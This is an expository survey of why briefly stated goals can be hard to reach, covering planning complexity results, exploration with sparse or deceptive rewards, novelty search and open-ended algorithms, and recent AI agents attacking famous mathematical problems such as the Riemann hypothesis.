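In the proof for unlimited goals, the extra goal conditions ensure that a successful plan takes its actions in the right order. The actions imitate a Turing machine, but each has only one precondition, which isn't enough to enforce the order. Bylander's goal makes up for this by fixing the final content of every square of the tape. Each action adds one fact and removes at least one, and the goal requires as many true facts as there were at the start. An agent that takes an action out of turn loses a fact it can never replace, so it misses the goal.

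Bylander reports a similar split for problems where actions' preconditions only require facts to be true and their effects only make facts false. Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete for these problems, but takes polynomial time if the number of goal conditions is limited. The difficulty of finding the shortest plan can also depend on the goal's length. If each action requires at most one fact to be true and makes only one fact true, finding the shortest plan is NP-complete when the number of goal conditions is unlimited, because one intermediate fact may help with several conditions and choosing the fewest intermediate facts is hard. With a limited number of conditions, it takes polynomial time.

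If each action has only one precondition and one effect, only long goals can be hard, because Bylander's algorithm handles the short ones. Planning for long goals is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. Edelkamp and colleagues measured how long a shortest plan can get when the goal specifies every fact. The maximum is 29 steps with five facts and 39 with six, where the conceivable limit is 63. Proving that no set of actions on six facts requires a longer plan took about two weeks on one processor core. Earlier experiments had led two of the researchers to conjecture that this maximum does not grow exponentially with the number of facts.

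These exceptions cover very limited environments. Even unlocking the door is outside the one-precondition case, because it requires both a locked door and a key.

### Chance and missing information

So far, the planner has known the state of the environment and what every action would do. Planning gets harder without this knowledge, even if the goal stays the same. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) supplied the last missing result in the table below, apart from the bottom row. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. 2EXPTIME contains those it can solve in doubly exponential time, where the exponent is itself exponential.

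| What the planner knows | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| The start state and the result of every action | PSPACE-complete |
| The current state, but not what an action will do | EXPTIME-complete |
| Neither the current state nor, perhaps, what an action will do | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Part of the current state, but not what an action will do | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| The odds of each result but never the current state; the plan must beat a given chance of success | Undecidable |

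Rintanen attributes the increases to two changes. If actions have unpredictable results, the plan needs a branch for each possible result. If the planner can't see the state, it has to track the set of states it might be in. Five true-or-false facts give 32 states but about 4 billion sets of states.

In probabilistic planning, each result of an action has a known probability, and the question is whether some plan reaches the goal with at least a given probability. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, gives the example of an agent on a beach whose goal is the single fact "castle". Building a castle works with probability 1/4, or 1/2 if there is already a moat, and digging a moat works with probability 1/2. With time for two actions, trying to build twice succeeds with probability 7/16, while digging and then building succeeds with probability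 3/8. So a plan exists if the agent needs a 40% chance of success, but not if it needs 50%.

That example is tiny, but Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that the general problem is EXPTIME-complete when the rules are written compactly and the agent can always see the state. It is PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps. EXPTIME is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time method can solve the general problem, however the open questions about P, NP and PSPACE are resolved.

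This result depends on the rules being compact. If the input lists every state separately instead of describing states by facts, the same kind of planning takes time polynomial in the length of the list, but the list is exponentially longer than the rules. The difficulty therefore comes from the size of the environment that a short set of rules can describe.

The undecidable case in the bottom row comes from Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. The agent sees nothing while it acts, so a plan is a fixed list of actions, which can be any length. A longer list may always succeed slightly more often, and no general method can compute a length beyond which the planner can stop looking. The problem is undecidable for any fixed required probability of success strictly between 0 and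 1, and Madani and colleagues showed that approximate versions are undecidable too. If the plan must be certain to succeed, the problem becomes decidable, because the exact probabilities no longer matter and the planner has only a finite number of sets of possible states to consider.

### Goals about what happens along the way

A STRIPS goal concerns only the final state. Many goals concern the whole course of events, such as "never let the tank overflow" or "answer every request". Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds the operators *next*, *eventually*, *always* and *until* to ordinary logic. For example, the formula "always (request → eventually grant)" means that every request is eventually granted.

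Working out a controller from such a formula is called synthesis, and it can be treated as a game that goes on forever. The environment chooses the inputs, such as the requests, and the controller chooses the outputs. The controller wins if the formula is true whatever the environment does. For example, no controller can satisfy "always (grant now if and only if a request comes next)". Many sequences of events satisfy this formula, but a controller can't know what the environment will do next. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) note in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that early attempts at synthesis made the mistake of checking only that some sequence satisfied the formula.

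In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner published a method that treats the environment as an opponent. It first turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads events as they happen and tracks whether they satisfy the formula. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. It may also rely on guesses about what comes next, and removing the guesses can add a second exponential. The running time is therefore doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and in the worst case no method can avoid this. Leaving out constants, a formula of length 5 would take 2^32 steps, or about 4 billion, and one of length 10 would take 2^1024, or about 10^308.

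Here the length of the goal affects difficulty separately from the length of the rules. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports that, in a fixed environment where actions have unpredictable outcomes, the computation needed to reach a given kind of state is polynomial in the goal's length. For goals in a version of LTL for finite sequences, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the goal's length but only EXPTIME-complete in the length of the rules. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) reports the same two results for ordinary LTL.

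It follows that a planner cannot always replace these temporal goals with "done" by adding a sign-off action and only a polynomial number of extra rules. If it could, it could solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem in exponential time, which is provably impossible because 2EXPTIME is strictly larger than EXPTIME.

This requires both temporal goals and unpredictable actions. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) points out that when actions are predictable, planning for temporal goals over finite sequences is PSPACE-complete, just as it is for ordinary goals. It also gives a polynomial translation into standard planning for goals that refer only to the present and past, such as "the door is open, and it has been locked at some point before". The translation adds only a little record-keeping to the rules.

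The form of a formula can matter as much as its length. Bloem and colleagues studied specifications of the form "if each of these m assumptions about the environment holds again and again, then each of these n guarantees holds again and again". Their method can find a controller in a number of steps proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states in the design. (Each step handles a whole set of states at once.) N can still be exponential in the number of variables, but the number of steps is no longer doubly exponential. They used the method to synthesise controllers for two small industrial designs, a buffer from IBM and an arbiter that decides which device may use a shared connection on a chip. Bloem and colleagues say the doubly exponential result had until then discouraged many engineers from trying synthesis.

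### No computable bound

If the environment can vary, there is no maximum number of steps that a goal of a given length, such as 100 bits, can take. For example, the goal "the top bit is 1" has a fixed length, but reaching it on a counter can take more than any given number of steps if the counter has enough bits.

Suppose instead that the environment is fixed as a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory, and each goal is "run program p until it stops", where p does eventually stop. The length of the goal is the length of p plus a few words. There are finitely many programs of each length n, so there is a longest running time, T(n), among those that stop. T(n) is an upper bound on the work needed for these goals, but no program can compute T(n) or any function that is always at least as large.

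The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some program could compute a function f with f(n) ≥ T(n) for every n. To find out whether a program of length n ever stops, one could run it for f(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. This method would work for every program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it stops. So for any computable function, such as 2^n or 2^(2^n), some achievable goals take longer.

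Even very small programs give an idea of how fast T grows. A two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops can run for at most 107 steps if it has four internal states, and at most 47,176,870 if it has five.

The goal "prove this statement" behaves in the same way. If a system of axioms proves only true statements and is strong enough to follow a computation step by step, it can prove "program p stops" exactly when p does stop, because a record of the run is a proof. Suppose some computable function of a statement's length gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement. Then a computer could decide whether a program stops by checking all proofs up to that limit. No computer can decide this for every program, so for any computable function, some provable statement has a shortest proof longer than the function gives for its length.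 A particular famous conjecture may still have a short proof, and AI agents have proved some famous conjectures.

Planning becomes undecidable when the language can keep naming new objects, such as "the box around the box around b", because the number of possible states is then infinite. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, worked out when this happens. A planner that tries longer and longer plans will find one that works if one exists, but it may search forever if there is none. If a limit on the length of the shortest plan could be computed from the lengths of the goal and the rules, the planner could stop there and planning would be decidable, so no such computable limit exists.

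### Why planning is often easy anyway

All these results concern the worst case. They prove that some problems in a family are hard, but don't show how often an agent will meet one. Aiello and Georgievski warn that worst-case complexity may reveal very little about the average problem or a particular area of application. Planning researchers also judge their methods on benchmark problems. In other work, Bylander showed that most STRIPS problems are easy under certain assumptions about their distribution.

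In the blocks world, a common textbook example, an agent rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A goal for a thousand blocks may list 999 conditions, but the agent can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most 2,000 moves and little computation. Bylander attributes this ease to the structure of the rules, which can be encoded so that every action changes one fact and never requires a fact to be false. Finding the *fewest* moves is NP-hard, so requiring an optimal plan can make an easy problem difficult without adding any conditions to the final state.

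Practical planners decide where to search first using heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. A popular way to get an estimate is to assume that actions never undo anything. Every fact that becomes true then stays true, so the planner can accumulate facts until it has all the ones in the goal. For the locked door this gives three steps, which is correct. For the 50-bit counter it gives 50 steps instead of about 5.6 × 10^14, because it ignores that setting each bit resets all the lower ones. Both goals are short, but their rules differ, and the heuristic works well where actions rarely undo one another's results.

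Language models can now find plans too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks based on a recent planning competition and checked every proposed plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks, and the best conventional planner solved 234, so each left about a third unsolved.

Corrêa and colleagues also removed the meaning from the task descriptions, leaving the models with only the formal rules. The models then did worse, although Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed competitive with the best conventional planners. The formal problem and the number of facts in each goal were the same in both versions. A plausible explanation is that models trained on human text use words such as "truck" to guess which plans are likely to work.

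## Why are some short goals so hard to reach by trial and error?

An agent that doesn't know the rules has to act and see what happens, while a planner that knows them can look for a solution before acting. The relevant measure of difficulty for the agent is therefore the number of trials it needs. Even a short goal can take enormously many, either because the agent gets no feedback until it succeeds or because the feedback is misleading.

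### No reward until the door opens

Suppose a lock has two buttons, and the door opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses. An agent that makes 20 random presses per attempt has a 1 in 2^20 chance of success each time, so it needs about a million attempts on average. At one press per second, this takes about eight months. Each extra press in the sequence doubles the average number of attempts, but the description of the goal is still "open the door".

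*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a "combination lock" like this one to warn about a common exploration method. The agent mostly repeats whatever has worked best so far and occasionally tries something at random. This is merely inefficient when every choice earns an immediate reward. On the lock, the agent has no success to repeat until it first opens the lock, so the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

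The difficulty depends a lot on what the agent can see. If a light goes out after a wrong press, the agent can open the lock within 21 attempts. It learns from each failure which press was wrong and presses the other button at that point next time, so after 20 failures it knows the whole sequence. Without the light, it can only try the sequences one by one, as in the search for the all-zeros hash, even though the goal and the correct sequence are the same.

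Language models can get stuck in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If every answer scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce and the model doesn't change. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this with a graph-search task. They tried methods that reward intermediate steps, encourage varied answers or work out which steps deserve credit, but none helped a model that never produced a correct answer. When they added easier versions of the task to the training set, the model learned those first and eventually solved the hard version, with no change to the learning algorithm.

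### Goals without a deadline

Some short goals are also hard to learn because no fixed number of trials is enough to be confident of having learned them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved this for goals written in linear temporal logic, the language of "always" and "eventually". They showed that a learning algorithm can guarantee that it will very probably have a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of trials only if the goal is decided within a finite horizon. This means that some fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has met the goal. The limit on trials may depend on the number of states and actions and on how good and how certain the result must be, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

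"Eventually reach the exit" fails this test. Suppose an agent is in a room with two buttons. Each press of one button has a small probability p of opening the exit, and each press of the other has the same probability of trapping the agent permanently. Otherwise, nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which. It can practise and restart as often as it likes, but then it has to commit to a policy.

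The best policy is to keep pressing the exit button, which works with certainty in the long run, however small p is. But if nothing happens during practice, the agent can only guess, and it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible rooms. The probability that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)^N. So to keep the risk of a bad policy below δ, the agent needs

½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

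For a 10% risk, the minimum number of practice presses is as follows:

| Chance that a press does anything | Practice presses needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.6 million |

The agent doesn't know p, so it can't tell which row it is in. For any number of presses it chooses, there is a room where that number is too small. "Never fall into the cell" has the same problem.

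Adding a deadline removes this difficulty. Suppose the goal is to reach the exit within 100 steps, and each press of the right button works with probability p. If p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong button barely lowers the agent's chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent can learn which button is right with a reasonable amount of practice.

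The goal "always a" takes two symbols in temporal logic but cannot be learned with a guarantee, while "a holds for 100 steps" can be, even though its formula has 100 terms. The length itself isn't the cause, since a language that includes numbers can express the 100-step goal in a few characters. Knowing more about the environment can restore the guarantee. For example, if the agent knows that no possible event has a probability below one in 1,000, it can work out how much practice is enough.

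The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment. An agent in a room where one button press in ten does something will usually learn the right button quickly, even though nobody could have guaranteed this in advance.

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) later identified a large class of goals that can be learned with a guarantee. They treat a goal as a rule that scores an infinite sequence of events. The rule is uniformly continuous if, for any margin ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two sequences with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous goal is learnable, because the agent can ignore everything after step H. Every goal whose score a program can compute to any desired accuracy is also learnable. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

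The goal "eventually reach the exit" is not continuous, because two sequences can be identical for a million steps and still score differently, 1 if the exit is reached later and 0 if it never is. A common substitute is to discount the reward, for example by giving 0.99^T for reaching the exit at step T. After 459 steps, the remaining reward is less than 0.01, so later events hardly affect the score. Yang and colleagues proved that several discounted substitutes for temporal goals are learnable.

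But discounting changes the goal. Suppose a quick route reaches the exit at step 10 half the time and otherwise ends in the cell, while a slow route always reaches the exit at step 200. An agent that only needs to get out eventually should take the slow route. With the discount, the quick route is worth about 0.45 and the slow one about 0.13, so the agent should take the quick route. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 brings the discounted goal closer to the original, but the 2021 theorem implies that no fixed number of trials is enough to determine, in every environment, how close to 1 it needs to be.

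### Misleading scores

When rewards are rare, a designer may give partial credit. In a maze, an agent could score higher the closer it ends up to the exit. This works badly if a dead end passes near the exit and the real route starts by leading away from it. An objective is *deceptive* if its score leads a search away from the steps needed to reach it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they first have to push their fingers together.

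*PC-PG* (2020) tests learning algorithms on a deceptive version of the combination lock. The lock has ten buttons. Each correct press brings a small penalty, while a wrong press brings none but makes success impossible. The penalties for a full sequence total only about 1, and opening the better of two such locks earns a reward of 5. But an agent that tries to avoid the penalties learns to press a wrong button as soon as possible. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded when the sequence was two presses long and failed on anything longer. An algorithm that kept track of where it had been and explored outwards from there succeeded at every length tested.

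A designer can't tell from a goal's wording whether its score will be deceptive. "Reach the exit" is the same length in every maze. A score based on distance along the corridors would lead the agent directly to the exit, but computing it requires a map, so the designer would first have to solve the maze.

### Searching for novelty

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, doesn't use the goal to guide the search at all. In their maze experiments, neural networks steered a simulated robot, and the search worked as follows:

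1. Start with a population of small, simple networks.
2. Let each network steer the robot for a fixed time, and record where the robot ends up.
3. Score each network by how far its end point x is from the k nearest end points, μ₁ to μ_k, among the current population and an archive of past discoveries: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
4. Add any sufficiently novel end point to the archive.
5. Breed new networks from the highest scorers, with random changes that sometimes add neurons or connections, and go back to step 2.
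6. Stop if a robot happens to reach the exit.

Early on, a robot can score well by getting stuck somewhere new. Once the archive covers the easy places to get stuck, the only way to score well is to get past more walls. A robot that stops in a dead end other robots have already visited scores very low, even if the dead end is right next to the exit.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with two other versions of the same evolutionary algorithm, one that rewarded ending close to the exit and one that chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

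| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, and rewarding closeness needed 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random. A two-legged robot walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds with controllers evolved by novelty search, compared with 2.9 metres when the algorithm rewarded distance.

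Other researchers have found the same pattern in different mazes. In the most deceptive maze tested in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewarding progress towards the exit never succeeded in 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, a related method that rewards behaviour for differing from what past trends predict, succeeded in 67.

The bottom row of the first table shows the main weakness of novelty search. With two outer walls removed, a robot can wander off into empty space, where it keeps reaching new spots without learning anything about the maze. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better there. This suggests that novelty search works best when the environment limits what an agent can do.

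Novelty search also depends on someone deciding which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by its end point, a natural choice for a task about reaching a place. When they instead used the end point's distance from the exit, treating all end points at the same distance as identical, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. So the method uses some knowledge of the task even though it doesn't use the goal.

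Giving up the goal is not always necessary. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divides a maze into regions and treats the reward earned in each region as a separate objective, so that the rewards add up to the original one. The selection method considers the objectives one at a time, so a robot that does well in an out-of-the-way region can be selected even if its total reward is low. Performance improved with the number of objectives. With 16 or 64, the method outperformed MAP-Elites, a popular algorithm that explicitly keeps a varied collection of solutions.

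### Pictures nobody planned

Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed pictures. They choose the ones they like from a small set, the site generates variations on those, and they choose again. They can also publish a picture for others to breed further. The site stores each picture as a small network of mathematical functions that calculates every pixel's brightness from its position, so the network is a short description of the picture.

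On Picbreeder, one line of pictures led to a convincing skull in 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and people chose them because they liked them, without trying to make a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then tried to breed the skull and five other Picbreeder images on purpose. They used the same kind of network and the same algorithm for varying it, but replaced the visitors' choices with a score for similarity to the target. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, with ten times as many pictures per generation as on the website.

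| Target | Functions in original network | Connections | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 7 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 10 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 9 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 25 | 75 | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 23 | 57 | 74 | 0 |

The size of a picture's network is a rough guide to the picture's description length, and the two pictures with the smallest networks were the easiest to find again. But no run reproduced Warp, even though it has a smaller network than Eye and took visitors fewer generations to find.

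Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would make the problem worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure would give them even lower scores. The one run that reproduced the eye took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 on the website, and went through pictures that did resemble the target. Even the successful networks were larger than the originals, usually two to four times as large. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the search adding small pieces to improve the match instead of finding a simple overall structure.

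The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Picbreeder's visitors only had to find something interesting, and countless pictures other than a skull would have done. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that breeding the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person, and that visitors who arrive with a particular picture in mind often find the site frustrating. They reply that reliably producing interesting pictures is an achievement in itself. That is reasonable, but it is a different achievement from reaching a given goal.

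In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to science, invention and careers. They accept that objectives work well for modest goals, but argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble it, so people who keep only the steps that seem to bring them closer will discard steps they need. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but nobody developed vacuum tubes to build a computer. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more technically that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score indicates which way to go. Stanley therefore recommends collecting stepping stones without worrying about where they lead.

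The maze results support this advice better than Picbreeder does, because novelty search found an exit that the experimenters had chosen in advance. But a small maze has relatively few places where a search can end. In a larger space of possibilities, someone who collects stepping stones at random may never find the ones that lead to the goal.

### Stepping stones between problems

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, kept goals but used an algorithm to generate new ones. Their agents are simulated two-legged walkers that must cross obstacle courses. POET starts with one walker on flat ground. It repeatedly alters existing courses to make new ones, keeping only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers and favouring the most unusual. Meanwhile, it trains each walker on its own course and periodically tests walkers on one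 another's courses, replacing a course's walker if another does better.

Through these transfers, training on a harder course can lead to a better solution on an easier one. In one run, the walker on flat ground, the easiest course, learned to shuffle along in a crouch. This let it make progress, and small changes to its gait didn't improve it. POET moved a copy to a course with low stumps, where crouching made it trip, and the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved the upright walker back to flat ground, it replaced the crouching one and went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

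Wang and colleagues then took some of the difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each one. A walker needed 230 points to pass. On three courses, the best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these ones learned to move forward and freeze in front of the first serious obstacle.

The researchers then tried a conventional curriculum, a series of obstacle courses that got steadily closer to the target, with the same amount of training as POET. It often worked for the easiest of three grades of difficult course but fell short on the harder two. Without transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest grade.

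As with Picbreeder, the test favours the open-ended method, because POET had already solved every target course. Wang and colleagues say that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target. Their results are good evidence that a direct attempt can fail even when a solution exists, but they don't show how often POET would solve a course that someone else had picked.

### What counts as open-ended

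Processes like these are called open-ended because they keep producing new and interesting results without a fixed final target. "New" and "interesting" are vague, so Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define them in terms of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's T-th product after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

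- **Novelty.** Some later product is always harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the history always helps. For every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

(E is the average over any randomness in the system.)

Novelty alone would be too easy to achieve. A television showing random static never repeats a picture, but it isn't open-ended under this definition, because a viewer soon learns that it is static and then has nothing more to discover. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because although every channel is a surprise, the earlier ones don't help the viewer predict the next.

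Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs new aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs surprising and learn from them, a mouse would learn nothing, and an alien who knew far more might not be surprised. They also allow that a system may be open-ended only for a while. POET, for example, would stop being open-ended once its walkers could cross every course that its obstacle settings can describe.

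One of their examples is AlphaGo, whose only goal is to win. During training, it kept discovering strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from. It improved by playing against itself, so each improvement also gave it a stronger opponent. A short, fixed goal can therefore drive an open-ended process if the environment gets harder as the agent improves.

### Natural selection

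Evolution is an open-ended process. It has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years under one simple criterion, surviving and reproducing.

One reason is that organisms can meet the criterion in many ways. *Enhanced POET* (2020) gives the example of giraffes and caterpillars, which are very different solutions to eating leaves from trees. The trees evolved too, so evolution creates new problems as it solves old ones. The criterion stays the same length while the environment in which organisms have to meet it becomes richer.

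Biologists disagree about how much of this complexity is due to selection. Lehman and Stanley side with those who think much of it arises passively. On this view, life started about as simple as it could be, so random change was bound to produce some more complex organisms. Strong selection, on the same view, can even limit complexity by eliminating imperfect intermediate forms. Lehman and Stanley describe evolution as partly a passive search for novelty among organisms that meet a minimal standard, and acknowledge that this is controversial.

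Evolution is weak evidence about how to reach a chosen goal. It produced flight without aiming at it, so we can't infer from its success how long a search aimed at flight would have taken.

### Evolving programs against a score

The best evidence against a strong reading of Stanley and Lehman's thesis comes from systems that evolve computer programs. These systems pursue an explicit goal throughout, which a person sets by supplying a program that scores candidate solutions. A language model proposes changes to existing candidates, and the system tests the results and keeps the promising ones to build on.

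Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. Its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best-known earlier approach, which applies a 1969 method by Volker Strassen twice, uses 49.

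These are new results on problems mathematicians had worked on for decades, so an explicit target doesn't rule out ambitious discoveries. But the systems also keep candidates other than the highest scorer. FunSearch evolves several separate populations so that one early success can't take over, and AlphaEvolve combines this with ideas from MAP-Elites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code to get better at programming, keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch off from ones that aren't currently the best. It raised its score on a benchmark of real software problems from 20% to 50%, and did less well when its developers removed the archive and had it always build on the latest version.

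The problems also suit this approach because a program can check each candidate quickly. A set of 500 points scores more than a set of 490, so the system learns something from almost every attempt. Language models also use a great deal of human knowledge to propose changes, while novelty search in the maze started from random networks. None of this would help with the combination lock if no light showed the agent which presses were right.

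### An agent that chooses its own goals

Novelty search has no measure of what is interesting. Language models might also supply one, because they have learned from human writing what people care about. Hughes and colleagues point to Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model proposes its next task, and the agent saves the skills it has tested so it can combine them later.

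In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tried something similar without a game to provide structure. They let Qwen3-4B, a small language model, run code and read and write files. When a user gave it no instructions, it had to set itself a task, carry it out and save notes for the next run.

The agent carried out its tasks well but chose them poorly. Over many runs, it decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. All are common programming exercises, so it was probably repeating patterns from its training data. It also set itself the same task again if it had failed to record finishing it or had saved the result without naming the task. It produced the most varied tasks when instructed to record each task, its actions and their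 results. These notes served the same purpose as the archive in novelty search.

When a user asked for more original tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it. Nachkov and colleagues observed the agent's behaviour but didn't measure it, and they used a small model that had probably never been trained to set tasks. They think language models could get much better at setting tasks if training rewarded them for managing their memory and choosing tasks that build on earlier ones.

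## Which short goals have AI agents reached, and which do they miss?

The small language model that Nachkov and colleagues studied mostly set itself programming exercises when left to choose its own goals. People give AI agents much harder goals, many of which also fit on one line. In 2026, agents reached some of these one-line goals and fell well short of others.

### Famous problems in mathematics

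The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that if ζ(s) = 0, then s either is a negative even integer or has a real part of ½. The conjecture matters because the zeros of the function determine the distribution of the prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls the statement "relatively compact" and notes that mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years.

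The statement is just as short in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It takes a few lines, but only because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already defines complex numbers and the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work needed to add the zeta function and state the Riemann hypothesis. The statement's length in Lean is therefore a conditional description length, with Mathlib as the background knowledge.

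On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge had no ordinary paper to go with it, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they list four checks:

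1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent programs checked every step of the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

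Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took months of repeated, expert-guided work to find and about a day to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts those months of work with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which took a single prompt each. Open problems are usually short to state once the reader knows the definitions, so length is unlikely to explain why some took one prompt and another took months.

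The 17 million lines are only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a later proof may be far shorter. The length of the statement didn't indicate how long the proof would be, since no computable function of a statement's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof.

A few months earlier, Claude had failed to reach the same goal. On 12 August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had not proved the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. The successful proof came 100 days later. The wording of the goal hadn't changed, so the difference must lie in the model, the method, the guidance or the amount of work.

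*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky also argues that the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a problem that happened to be easy for AI, because people had so often named it in advance as the result to watch for. One could reasonably raise that doubt about the famous problems AI solved earlier.

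The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also fit on one line:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures how thick the fluid is, and f is any outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. A mathematician could win by proving that the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force, or by finding a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which it doesn't.

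The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026, with the results fully written in Lean. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed.
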